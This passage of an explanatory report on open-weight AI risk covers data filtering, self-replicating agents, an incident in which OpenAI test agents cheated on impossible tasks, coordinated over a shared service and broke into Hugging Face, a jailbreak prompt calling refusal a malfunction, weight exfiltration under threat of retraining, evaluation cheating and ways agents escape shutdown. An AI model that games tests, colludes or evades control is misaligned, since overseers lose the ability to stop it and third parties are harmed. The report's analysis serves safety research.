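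The release version was still far more capable than its predecessor, Kimi K3. The removals doubled the model's failure rate from 9.5% to 19%, which left it solving 81% of the tasks. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that K3 had solved 33.3%. The removals therefore cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over K3.

The effect was probably small for two reasons. Moonshot built K3.1 Pro on top of K3, so the model started with whatever K3 had already learned about security, and removing material from later training stages couldn't undo that. General programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep, also helps a great deal in exploiting a flaw. Moonshot seems to have succeeded in keeping it, since K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, close to the 66.4% scored by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

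In a statement quoted by The Indian Express, Moonshot defended the release by saying it did not want to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It ranked K3.1 Pro behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash is a better baseline than those models because it is also open-weight, and it scored 85.7% on Moonshot's test. By that measure, K3.1 Pro added little to what attackers could already get. Moonshot also argued that open models help defenders, such as teams checking old software that rarely gets a security review.

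The announcement came about a week after the Chinese government proposed export controls on some AI hacking tools. Repeating two stages of training probably took longer than a week, so Moonshot may have decided on the cuts before the proposal became public.

Maier considers the with-and-without comparison rare and useful, and suggests asking other developers for the same figures. The comparison covers the model as Moonshot prepared it for release, and doesn't measure how much of the missing 9.5 points an attacker could restore by fine-tuning the model on public security material. K3.1 Pro also has ordinary trained refusals. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, November 2026) found that these refusals stopped nearly all direct requests for harmful help but were easy to get around.

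### Which dangers filtering suits

Filtering works best when a dangerous ability depends on specialised facts that appear in a fairly distinct body of writing. Much of the knowledge in the *Deep Ignorance* test is of this kind. A model is unlikely to work out from unrelated text how a particular virus spreads between mammals, so removing the relevant virology papers leaves a gap in its knowledge that most users will never notice.

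Hacking is harder to separate from useful work. A programmer who repairs a flaw has to understand how someone could exploit it, and a model can learn much of the same reasoning from ordinary code and bug reports. Casper and colleagues give offensive hacking and defensive security as an example of abilities so intertwined that it is an open question whether filtering can limit one without the other. The results for K3.1 Pro suggest that filtering can do so only slightly, at least when the developer filters only the later stages.

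Filtering also does little to change general tendencies, such as producing toxic language or complying with harmful requests, and it doesn't work well on very narrow scientific topics. Casper and colleagues conclude from the research so far that developers get more durable results by removing text about a whole field. But this also harms legitimate users, since a model that knows no virology can't help a vaccine researcher. Removing a whole field would be easier to accept in a general-purpose assistant than in a model meant for laboratories.

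The results also depend on how a developer does the filtering. One version of filtering proved ineffective in gpt-oss, although other teams had succeeded with similar subjects. Developers seldom disclose how much data they removed or how much computing they used to remove it, so their results are difficult to compare. A filter built for English may miss the same information in another language. A model may also be able to infer a dangerous fact from many harmless ones, and researchers can't yet predict when that will happen. A developer may not discover that a filter has failed until the end of a long training run, and may then have to start again.

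### Supplying the missing information

A user can also give a filtered model the information it lacks by pasting a scientific paper into the request, or by connecting the model to a search engine or a collection of documents. The model then works from that text, and the user doesn't have to change its weights.

O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. They designed the questions to be hard for non-experts but trivial for anyone who had the abstract. The filtered models did well when the request included the abstract. Adding circuit breaking stopped them from using the text, so the two methods complement each other. But every combination of safeguards failed when the researchers fine-tuned the models before supplying the abstracts.

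Filtering still has value when a model can use a search engine. If the answer is in a paper that a search engine can find, a person could read the paper without a model, so the model may add little. The larger danger comes from tasks with many steps, in which the model has to choose what to search for, identify reliable sources and detect when something has gone wrong. Experts search their own subject better than outsiders do, and the same may be true of models. If so, a filtered model would remain a poor assistant for a complicated project even with a search engine. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

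A provider that hosts its model can use the same weakness to its advantage. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the provider could filter sensitive biology out of the model and keep it in a separate database, which the model could consult only for trusted users. A vaccine laboratory would then get full answers, while an anonymous customer would not. This depends on the provider controlling the database, whereas anyone running published weights can connect the model to a database of their own.

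## AI agents that keep running without their operator

Starting an agent can be irreversible even if the person who starts it publishes nothing. An agent keeps working until it finishes, runs out of resources it needs, or is shut down. Usually the person who started it can shut it down. But if they have lost access to the server, or the agent has copied itself to machines they don't know about, stopping it depends on whoever supplies those resources.

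| What the agent needs | Who can cut it off | What could get round this |
|---|---|---|
| A model | The provider, if the model is hosted; otherwise only someone who controls the machine | Another provider, or downloaded weights |
| Computing power | The cloud company or the machine's owner | A new rental, or another hacked machine |
| Money | A bank, payment company or cryptocurrency exchange | Cryptocurrency that the agent holds itself |
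| Credentials, such as passwords and access keys | The service that issued them | Other leaked or stolen credentials |
| Copies of itself | The owner of each machine that holds one | More copies |

An agent that calls a hosted model is little more than a control program and some credentials. It can quickly copy these to a hundred servers, but every copy sends its requests to the same provider, which can stop them all by blocking the account. The provider must first recognise the agent, which can be as hard as recognising someone distilling the model, because the requests may look ordinary and come through stolen accounts. As a last resort, the provider can switch the model off for everyone, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

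If the agent runs on downloaded weights, the model's developer has no connection to it and cannot switch it off. Someone has to find each machine it runs on and get the owner to stop it. An agent could also use a hosted model until it loses access and then switch to a downloaded one, so blocking its account would only make it less capable.

### Agents with their own money

A bank can close the account that pays for an agent's server. But any program can spend cryptocurrency if it has the private key, a long secret number that controls the money. If an agent generates the key itself and no person has a copy, nobody can simply empty its wallet. Companies that issue dollar-linked coins can still freeze them, exchanges can refuse to convert them, and cloud companies can turn away customers who won't identify themselves.

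Protected hardware can also take control away from the operator. Some processors and AI chips encrypt the memory a program uses, so that even the machine's owner can't read or change it. An agent that creates its key inside this memory can keep the key from its operator, who may also be unable to change the agent's instructions. An operator might want this for a trading agent, to assure investors that nobody can tamper with it. But an operator who hasn't included a stop command can't add one later, although the machine's owner can still turn off the power.

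The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, examined more than 1,000 finance-related tools that people had made available to agents. Between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing share of the new tools let agents carry out transactions instead of only reading data. The institute relied on public listings and didn't check that the tools worked as described. Its figures show that people are letting agents spend money, but not whether an agent could earn enough to pay for its own servers.

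### Tests of self-replication

The institute's RepliBench tests measure the separate skills an agent would need to copy itself across the internet. The tasks include passing a financial service's identity checks, buying computing power, obtaining model weights, and installing a copy and keeping it running. On 11 of the 20 evaluations, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models had exceeded 60%. The leading models were good at getting money and computing power, but struggled to install a copy and keep access to the machine.

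These scores don't measure the chance of completing the whole sequence. If an agent had a 60% chance of passing each of four stages, and the outcomes were independent, it would pass all four 13% of the time. The tasks are also simplified versions of the real ones, and the institute thought models at that time were unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

Clark (2025), in *Import AI 398*, describes an experiment at Fudan University in China that tested the copying step from start to finish. Researchers gave two open-weight models tools for operating a computer and told them to replicate themselves. One succeeded in 50% of trials and the other in 90%, but each had only ten trials, and neither had to break into another machine.

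In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) at Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI abilities, also tested whether an agent could break into the server it copied a model to. The agent had to find a flaw in a website, use it to get control of the server, copy a model and its control program there, and start the copy. An attempt succeeded only if the new copy answered requests. The table excludes attempts in which the model refused the task and lists the refusal rate separately.

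| Model | Weights published | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Yes | 62% | 9 of 47 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Yes | 19% | 16 of 48 | 33% |
| GPT-5 | No | 6% | 0 of 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | No | 56% | 12 of 36 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 | No | 0% | 2 of 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | No | 14% | 6 of 37 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | No | 10% | 29 of 36 | 81% |

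The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they installed a copy of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B instead. In some attempts, most often with Opus 4.6, the agent downloaded Qwen's weights from Hugging Face without anyone suggesting it. Published weights therefore let an agent built on a closed model leave behind a successor that the closed model's provider could not block, though the successor would probably be less capable. Anthropic, for example, could block an agent running on Claude, but not a Qwen model that the agent had already installed somewhere else.

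Copies could also make further copies. Air and colleagues started Qwen3.6-27B on a machine in Canada with a single set of instructions. It broke into a server in the United States and started a copy of itself there. That copy did the same to a server in Finland, and the copy in Finland did the same to one in India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the researchers then ended it. The test shows that such a chain is possible, but not how often one would succeed. In separate tests with the larger Qwen3.5 model, the success rate fell from 19% on the first server to 9% on the second and 6% on the third. At those rates, a chain with one try at each server would complete all three steps about once in a thousand attempts.

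The servers were also much easier targets than most real ones. Each had one simple flaw, no security monitoring, and login details stored where the agent could find them. The researchers told the agent where each server was and made sure the server had suitable AI chips. Air and colleagues think finding vulnerable servers with such chips is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory. Outside experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more worried about criminals using agents to automate familiar attacks than about agents spreading on their own initiative.

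However, all these models were out by May 2026, and developers have since released stronger ones. But the strongest open-weight models are harder to spread because of their size. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B is 119 gigabytes, takes about 16 minutes to copy at one gigabit per second, and runs on two H100s. Kimi K3 takes hours to copy and needs many more chips, even when compressed.

An agent that can copy itself may never try to. By December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute had seen no model attempt it spontaneously, though researchers have got models to try under particular conditions. In one experiment cited by Air and colleagues, Claude 3 Opus tried to copy out its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials after training on documents that said its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests, compared with 0.5% without that training. A person who wants a self-copying agent can tell it to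 copy itself, as Palisade did.

### When copies outpace removal

In 2024 METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, described a larger danger it called rogue replication, in which agents acquire their own resources, evade attempts to shut them down and multiply. Tests have demonstrated parts of this process, but a lasting population of such agents remains a projection.

To keep running, the agents would have to pay for computing or steal it. Air and colleagues put the rental price of the single A100 chip that runs Qwen3.6-27B at $1 to $2 an hour, so each copy would have to earn about $720 to $1,440 every 30 days. An agent on a hacked machine pays no rent, but it loses the machine when the owner notices.

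New copies would also have to appear at least as fast as people removed old ones. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for organisations to detect an intrusion. If each copy lasted ten days, it would need to make only one successor to keep the population steady. At a success rate of 6%, this would take about 17 attempts on suitable servers. Setting up a copy takes 30 to 60 minutes, so ten days would be plenty of time. If every copy made another each hour, one would become more than 16 million in a day, far more than the number of vulnerable servers with the right chips. The supply of these servers therefore limits growth much more than copying speed.

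Defenders could look for signs of a new copy, such as a very large file transfer followed by heavy use of AI chips. But companies that work with AI produce the same signs every day, and the copies in Palisade's tests had no fixed pattern to search for.

AI developers have become less likely to treat replication alone as a warning sign. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic removed it from the abilities that trigger its stricter ASL-3 safeguards, and that OpenAI made it a research topic and no longer delays releases because of it.

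### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents running OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face during a test of how well the models could hack. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and must exploit the flaw to retrieve a secret string as proof. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. OpenAI's technical report attributes most of the activity to an internal research model the company had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public, also took part.

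OpenAI meant to keep the agents away from the internet and from one another. But some of their tasks were accidentally impossible, and agents that got stuck began looking for ways to cheat. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had set up a way to exchange messages through a shared internal service. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

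The agents had already worked out how to produce the secret strings. In their written reasoning, they wrongly assumed that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained the strings. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI (2026) had said in its first statement on the incident that they were after the test solutions. METR's account draws on about 1,300 full records of agents' actions and reasoning, but its three investigators had only six days at OpenAI and left much of the analysis to AI tools that they describe as often unreliable.

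The agents first reached the public internet on 8 July and got into Hugging Face's internal systems on 11 July. By 13 July they had run commands on 41 of its servers, gained administrator access to part of its computing infrastructure, and downloaded four private code repositories and some private data. They also used customers' accounts on other online services.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, through a monitoring system that uses AI to pick out serious warnings. Its staff closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. The company investigated with GLM-5.2, but when it published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it still didn't know whose agents were responsible. It had found no tampering with the models and datasets it offers to the public.

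OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. Two days later, an alert about suspicious activity inside OpenAI's network led its staff to the ExploitGym agents, and on 20 July they linked the agents to the break-in.

OpenAI's staff had seen earlier signs. On 27 June they traced another alert to ExploitGym agents that were misusing the internal service to communicate, but advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July staff found that agents had taken over the service, and took it offline. They blocked the known weaknesses and resumed testing on 7 July, but the agents found another way out the next day.

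### What it took to stop the agents

The attack on Hugging Face ended before OpenAI knew about it. Hugging Face removed the agents from its systems, and many of the agents' runs had already ended on 12 July. METR could not establish why two batches that had started at different times stopped together.

OpenAI halted the remaining ExploitGym tests by 20 July, 12 days after the agents had reached the internet. It could do this because the models were still running on its own machines, although the agents had spread their activity to other companies' machines. Programs the agents had left at Hugging Face waited for instructions, which the agents could no longer send once the models stopped.

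Even so, finding every running version took time. By 23 July OpenAI had shut down all the work it knew of that used this family of research models, and had locked the weights. On 29 July it found and shut down one more, little-used version. Because OpenAI held the weights, it could keep looking until it had found every version. OpenAI had the power to stop an agent, but someone first had to notice the agent and decide that it was dangerous.

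The agents' keys and code remained after the agents were stopped. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found them and used them to regain administrator access to the shared service. An agent can also leave something lasting without escaping. SecurityBrief UK reported in August that an agent in a UK AI Security Institute test had submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented online identities to get it approved. A maintainer rejected the code, which would otherwise have remained in the project after the test ended.

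An agent inside an AI company might also be able to reach a model's weights. METR had begun studying such "rogue deployments" before the Hugging Face attack, and its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) presents a pilot assessment of agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. If agents copied the weights to an outside machine and ran the model there, the developer would lose the control that let OpenAI end the July incident.

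The developer of an open-weight model has already given up that control. According to The Straits Times' *China’s top AI model evaded testing environment, researchers say*, the security company Frontier Security found that Kimi K3 could escape an isolated test environment made by the UK AI Security Institute. Kimi K3 didn't go on to attack other companies.

If the 700 agents had run on downloaded weights, Hugging Face could still have removed them from its servers, but no developer could have cut off their access to the model. In July, Uren expected open-weight models to be capable of similar attacks soon, because the UK AI Security Institute had found the leading open models four to seven months behind the best closed ones. Anyone running hundreds of agents on a model as large as K3 would need dozens of advanced chips, and probably a cloud company to rent them from. That company could shut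 the agents down if it knew what they were doing.

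## What a release adds to attack and to defence

Someone who attacks with a newly published model could have used an older one, or no AI at all. To measure the marginal risk of a release, researchers would ideally give the same task to three similar groups: one with ordinary tools such as a search engine, one that also has the best existing open model, and one with the new model. Suppose 5% of the people with ordinary tools succeed, 9% of those with the older model and 12% of those with the new one. AI has raised the success rate by seven percentage points, but the new release accounts for only three of them.

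Zhang points out that it is often hard to agree on a baseline, and the result depends on who takes part. Zhang proposes describing attackers by their technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A model that adds little for a professional hacker may add a great deal for a beginner. A release can also lead more people to attempt attacks. If twice as many people attempt an attack and their chance of success stays the same, the expected harm still doubles.

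A trial of this kind would need about 430 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 5% to 10% at the usual significance level. Testing the model by itself on puzzles or simulated networks is much cheaper. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a machine learning professor, who warned Canadian legislators in February 2026 that such tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

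Hackers also do serious damage without AI or sophisticated code. According to Uren, the US Justice Department links Scattered Spider, a loose group of mostly young hackers, to more than 100 intrusions and over $100 million in ransom payments. Its leading members were especially good at talking help-desk staff into resetting or bypassing login checks. The hacker who wiped Romania's land registry in July 2026 got in with valid credentials. A model that excels at exploiting software flaws would have added little to these attacks.

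### How far open models trail

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gives open and closed models the same hacking tests to estimate how soon an ability spreads from closed models to open ones. It matches each open model with a leading closed model that scored about the same, and counts the months between their release dates. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at four to seven months in July 2026. On 70 separate exercises, the open model GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months before it. In simulated attacks on whole networks, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months before it. For open models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

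A more recent estimate is at the upper end of that range. Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3, the best open model on the research group Epoch AI's hacking index, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. This doesn't show that the gap has widened since July, because Epoch AI and AISI use different tests.

Estimates of how far open models lag in general ability vary even more. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed by an average of four months since January. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) put that model about six months behind overall but only four months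 at hacking.

CAISI combines the results of many tasks into one scale. A 400-point increase means ten times the odds of solving a task, so if one model solves half of a set of tasks, a model scoring 400 points higher should solve about 91% of them. Adding or removing a group of tasks changes the scores and therefore the number of months.

AISI describes the gap as preparation time. Defenders with access to the best closed models can use them to find and fix flaws before attackers get the same ability without the same safeguards. If defenders fixed half of the remaining vulnerable systems every two months, a quarter would still be vulnerable after four months and about 9% after seven.

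Some evidence of how companies use this time comes from Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gave Mythos Preview, a closed model that is very good at finding software flaws, to large American companies in April 2026. A post reproduced in Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* describes a study that compared 13 of them with 267 Chinese technology firms, which had no access. The 13 disclosed about 120% more flaws, or roughly 36 extra per company each month. Compared with 26 large firms outside China, the increase was only about 40%. The lower figure is probably closer to the model's real effect, since Anthropic had chosen large companies. Disclosing a flaw also doesn't protect users until they install the fix.

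The best closed models have since improved a great deal. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that two OpenAI models broke into a well-protected simulated company network in every run they completed. Unlike earlier test networks, this one had no planted route for the attacker. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours and $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

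If open models stay six or seven months behind, anyone could download a model with this ability by about the middle of 2027. But a real attack would often be harder than the one in the test. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was watching the network for intruders, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation.

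### The joint tests of Kimi K3

The most detailed public test of a leading open model, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), appeared on 23 July, four days before Moonshot published the model's weights.

ExploitBench tests models on 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. Its score is the share of milestones it reaches, which range from triggering the flawed code to making V8 run any code the attacker chooses.

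The other test, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and can use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. The table combines the joint results with the more precise ExploitBench scores in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

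| Result | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% |
| V8 flaws used to run the attacker's own code | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete attacks in The Last Ones | 1 of 10 | None reported | 6 and 7 of 10 for the two best |

Kimi K3 was clearly better than GLM-5.2, the strongest open model before it, and far worse than the best closed ones. Its single complete attack still matters because it came about three months after Mythos Preview became, in April, the first model of any kind to finish The Last Ones. Kimi K3 finished much less reliably than a later version of Mythos Preview, which AISI had reported succeeded in six of ten attempts.

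Ten attempts are too few to measure Kimi K3's reliability. With one success in ten, the true rate could plausibly be from under 1% to about 45%. If the rate is 10%, someone who attacked ten such networks would have a 65% chance of getting all the way through at least one.

For most criminals, the difference between Kimi K3 and the closed models is smaller than it looks in the table. The testers had switched off the American providers' safeguards, which customers normally can't do. Kimi K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of the attacks. In practice, a criminal may therefore have to choose between a weaker model that helps and a stronger one that often refuses.

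The simulated network was also much easier to attack than a well-run real one. It had no active defenders or defensive software, and the test did not penalise the model for actions that would have set off alarms. The testers had planted a route to the goal and let the model start inside the network. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once someone directs it to and gives it access.

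Other limits of the tests could make the danger look smaller than it is. The testers ran only some of their hacking tests on Kimi K3, and they measured the model working alone. A skilled person could steer it past steps where it gets stuck, and an attacker could fine-tune it on security material.

The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3 did poorly at hacking because Moonshot had distilled Claude, whose safeguards block advanced hacking requests, so the answers Moonshot collected would have contained little about hacking. This is plausible but depends on the disputed claim that distillation contributed much to Kimi K3. Whatever the cause, the weakness didn't last, since K3.1 Pro did far better than Kimi K3 on Moonshot's own hacking test three months later.

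### What an attempt costs

A weaker model can still be more useful to an attacker if it is cheap enough to run many times. At the developers' advertised prices, AISI calculated that an attempt using 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one Opus attempt, an attacker could make 71 with V4-Pro. The extra attempts help only if the model sometimes gets past the hardest step, and V4-Pro made less progress than the other two in The Last Ones.

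By November 2026, cheap open models were doing much better. Vals, a company that evaluates AI models, built two simulated company networks and had two models attack them: a DeepSeek model and GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, which OpenAI offers only to approved customers. OpenAI's model completed about 81% of the objectives and DeepSeek's 73%, Mediafax reports. The gap was larger in the harder network, where the attacker had to break into one company to reach another. There, OpenAI's model completed 27 of 31 objectives and DeepSeek's completed 21. An attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek's model and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's.

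On some tasks, open models may not be behind closed ones. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* describes a comparison by A Security, an Israeli company, which planted 14 flaws in each of its test websites. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws per run at $0.81 each. The best closed model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, found 86% at $9.54 each. But the difference between 86% and 93% is one flaw in 14, the test included no model from Anthropic, and the costs leave out parts of a full scan.

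High scores also need checking, because a model that breaks a test's rules to find an answer may not have the skill the test is meant to measure. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the testing company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 had completed some multistage attacks but had also cheated to get correct answers in its evaluations.

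### A documented attack

In early November 2026, the non-profit Malbear Labs found a server from which an AI agent had been attacking companies for more than two weeks. The agent used DeepSeek Flash, and its main target was a European telecommunications company (Mascellino, 2026, *Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom*). Malbear Labs called the campaign Operation Snowball.

The unknown operator had written a 78,000-character prompt telling the model that refusing a request was a malfunction. The agent never refused in more than 70 sessions. It treated the campaign as a video game, giving itself up to 50 points for getting into a server and 2,000 for breaking into a security platform. According to Știrile ProTV's *Atacuri cibernetice cu ajutorul IA. 14 companii, vizate în două săptămâni*, the agent compromised the company and 13 affiliated firms. It gained access to millions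 of medical records and copied thousands of customers' billing records.

The operator mostly checked progress and set the next goal, sometimes with a message as short as "Continue". Anna Pham, who founded Malbear Labs and discovered the server, thought the agent had done more in two weeks than the operator could have done without a team. This is one investigator's judgment, but laboratory tests rarely include such a comparison with unaided work.

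It is less clear from the case what publishing the weights added. Mascellino doesn't say whether the operator ran the model on private machines or paid a company for access. A company could have closed the account once it noticed the attacks. The operator got round the safeguards with a prompt, a method that can also work on a hosted model.

### The evidence on biological weapons

Before publishing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out the worst an attacker could do with it. Its researchers fine-tuned copies to be as capable as possible at biological and hacking tasks, and let the biology version search the web during training. Even then, the copies did slightly worse than OpenAI's closed o3 model and about as well as other open models. OpenAI went ahead with the release, although its researchers concluded that it could still add some new biological capability, as Zhang reports.

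This method addresses an important weakness of ordinary testing by measuring the model after an attacker has altered it. But a later attacker may have better data or fine-tuning methods. The tests also measured only answers to questions, including questions about practical laboratory problems, so they couldn't show whether a beginner who read those answers could do the work.

It has since become harder to show that closed models are safe. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it couldn't confidently rule out that the model would help moderately resourced state weapons programmes. If open models trail closed ones by four to eight months in biology, as they do in general ability, models at that level would have become downloadable between June and October 2026. But AISI warns against applying its hacking results to other subjects, and the gap in biology could be larger or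 smaller.

CAISI tested how often GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions and how much relevant detail it gave, but not whether its answers were correct. The model answered more often and in more detail than the American models tested, though less often than other Chinese models. These results are a minimum for how much it will answer, because anyone who has the weights can remove the refusals.

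To turn correct answers into a weapon, an attacker still has to get the materials, carry out the laboratory work and find a way to spread the result. Some of this depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people usually learn by working beside someone experienced. Qi Haotian, replying to Chan, argues that AI design tools for biology are most dangerous when laboratory oversight is weak, materials are easy to get across borders and tacit knowledge spreads online.

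Help with part of the work can still make a large difference. If a project has five stages and a beginner has a 30% chance of completing each, the chance of completing all five is about 0.24%. A model that raises the chance to 90% for two planning stages, and does nothing for the three laboratory stages, would raise the overall chance to 2.2%. Nine times as many beginners would succeed, though nearly all would still fail. These numbers are invented, and measuring the real ones would require trials in which people do harmless laboratory work with and without a model.

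### What defenders gain

Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 after the July 2026 intrusion is the best-documented defensive use of an open model. Claude Opus and Fable, both hosted models, had refused to analyse the attack records, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. Agents running GLM-5.2 then reconstructed the timeline, listed the stolen credentials and separated real damage from decoys. Because the model ran on Hugging Face's own machines, the analysis did not send the credentials in those records outside the company.

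Defenders need this kind of help more when attackers use agents. Fortune reports that most of the actions against Hugging Face failed, but the agents could quickly replace each failed approach, and every attempt left more evidence for the defenders to interpret. A security team reading the records by hand would fall behind.

The benefits of a release, like its risks, should be measured against what people could already do without it. Hugging Face compared the few hours its analysis took with the days such work would usually take. It did not compare GLM-5.2, which had been public for only about a month, with an older open model. The case is therefore stronger evidence that defenders need some capable model of their own than that they needed this release. Hosted models could also meet more of the need if their providers recognised legitimate investigators. Hugging Face recommends having a model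 vetted and ready before an attack, and says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

Open models also make routine security checks cheaper. At $0.81 per flaw, a small company could afford to test its website far more often than it could with a human specialist, but it would have to supervise the agent carefully. In A Security's test, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash strayed from its assigned task more often than the other models. An attacker would hardly care if an agent strayed, but a defender's agent could end up probing systems that belong to someone else.

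### Why hacking and biology differ

A software company can use the same model as its attackers, find the same flaw and fix it. One patch can then protect millions of users, so Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, claims that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* also quotes Papadatos, of SaferAI, who considers this overstated because a hospital can't change its methods in a week, as a ransomware group can.

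Both views can be right about different systems. A browser that updates itself overnight gains a lot when flaws become easier to find, but a hospital scanner whose manufacturer no longer issues patches gains almost nothing, and each new AI model makes its known flaws easier to exploit. Zhang adds that defenders have to guard every way in when an attacker needs only one, and that they can't yet fully trust AI tools in critical systems. Early polling of experts suggests that attackers may have the advantage, at least in the short term. In the longer term, defenders could gain the advantage wherever they can fix flaws faster than new ones appear.

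Biology has no equivalent of a software patch. Knowing how someone might make a virus more contagious doesn't make people immune to it, and a vaccine can take years to develop and distribute. A company can often restore files that an attacker has encrypted from a backup, but nobody can reverse the deaths in a pandemic. On the other hand, a biological attacker has to do difficult physical work, while a hacker can try again within minutes.

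This physical work also gives defenders places to intervene. Michael O'Hanlon, writing in the same collection as Chan, suggests screening people who want to use advanced equipment for making DNA. Screening doesn't require giving the public a model that can help design a pathogen. It can miss some biological laboratories, because they don't have the large, distinctive buildings that make nuclear sites easier to find.

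For some other harms, publication gives defenders almost no help. When someone uses an open image model to make synthetic child sexual abuse material, the victims can't protect themselves by running the same model.

A delay before release therefore helps more against some dangers than others. In six months, software companies with early access to a similar model can find and patch many of the flaws that a new model could exploit. But six months is too short to develop and distribute vaccines against whatever pathogen an attacker might choose to make.

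## Finding out which model was used, who published it and who ran it

After an attack, "attribution" can mean four findings: which model the attacker used, which earlier model that one came from, who published it, and who ran it. Investigators may establish one of these without the others. In Operation Snowball, Malbear Labs worked out that the agent used DeepSeek Flash, but not who ran the agent. When Hugging Face disclosed the July 2026 intrusion, it knew what the agents had done but not whose they were.

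| Question | Useful evidence | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| Which model produced a text or carried out an attack? | Provider's logs, files on the attacker's server, watermarks, statistical tests | The provider, or whoever finds the server |
| Which base model does a derivative come from? | The weights, answers to test questions, planted fingerprints, training records | Anyone who can download or query the model; only the developer has the training records |
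| Who published it? | Account details, upload records, individually marked copies | The website, internet companies, the original developer |
| Who operated it? | Accounts, prompts, payments, network addresses, the operator's devices | The provider of a hosted model, cloud companies, police |

### Comparing weights

People who upload a derivative model often don't name its parent, the model it was made from. Hugging Face held 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites earlier research that found no documented parent for more than 60% of the models on the site. If a base model turns out to have a dangerous fault, or a stolen model reappears under a new name, someone has to work out from the files which models were derived from which.

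Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly, so a derivative still resembles its parent. A model has dozens of layers, each with several large blocks of weights. One test measures how widely the weights vary within the same block of every layer. This gives a curve with one point per layer, and the test calculates the correlation between two models' curves. Unrelated models usually score between 0.3 and 0.7. In July 2025 an anonymous group reported a score of 0.927 for Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei denied copying Qwen, the group's analysis disappeared from the internet, and no neutral party could repeat it.

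Investigators can also compare individual weights at the same positions in both files. If *a* and *b* are the two lists of weights, their cosine similarity is

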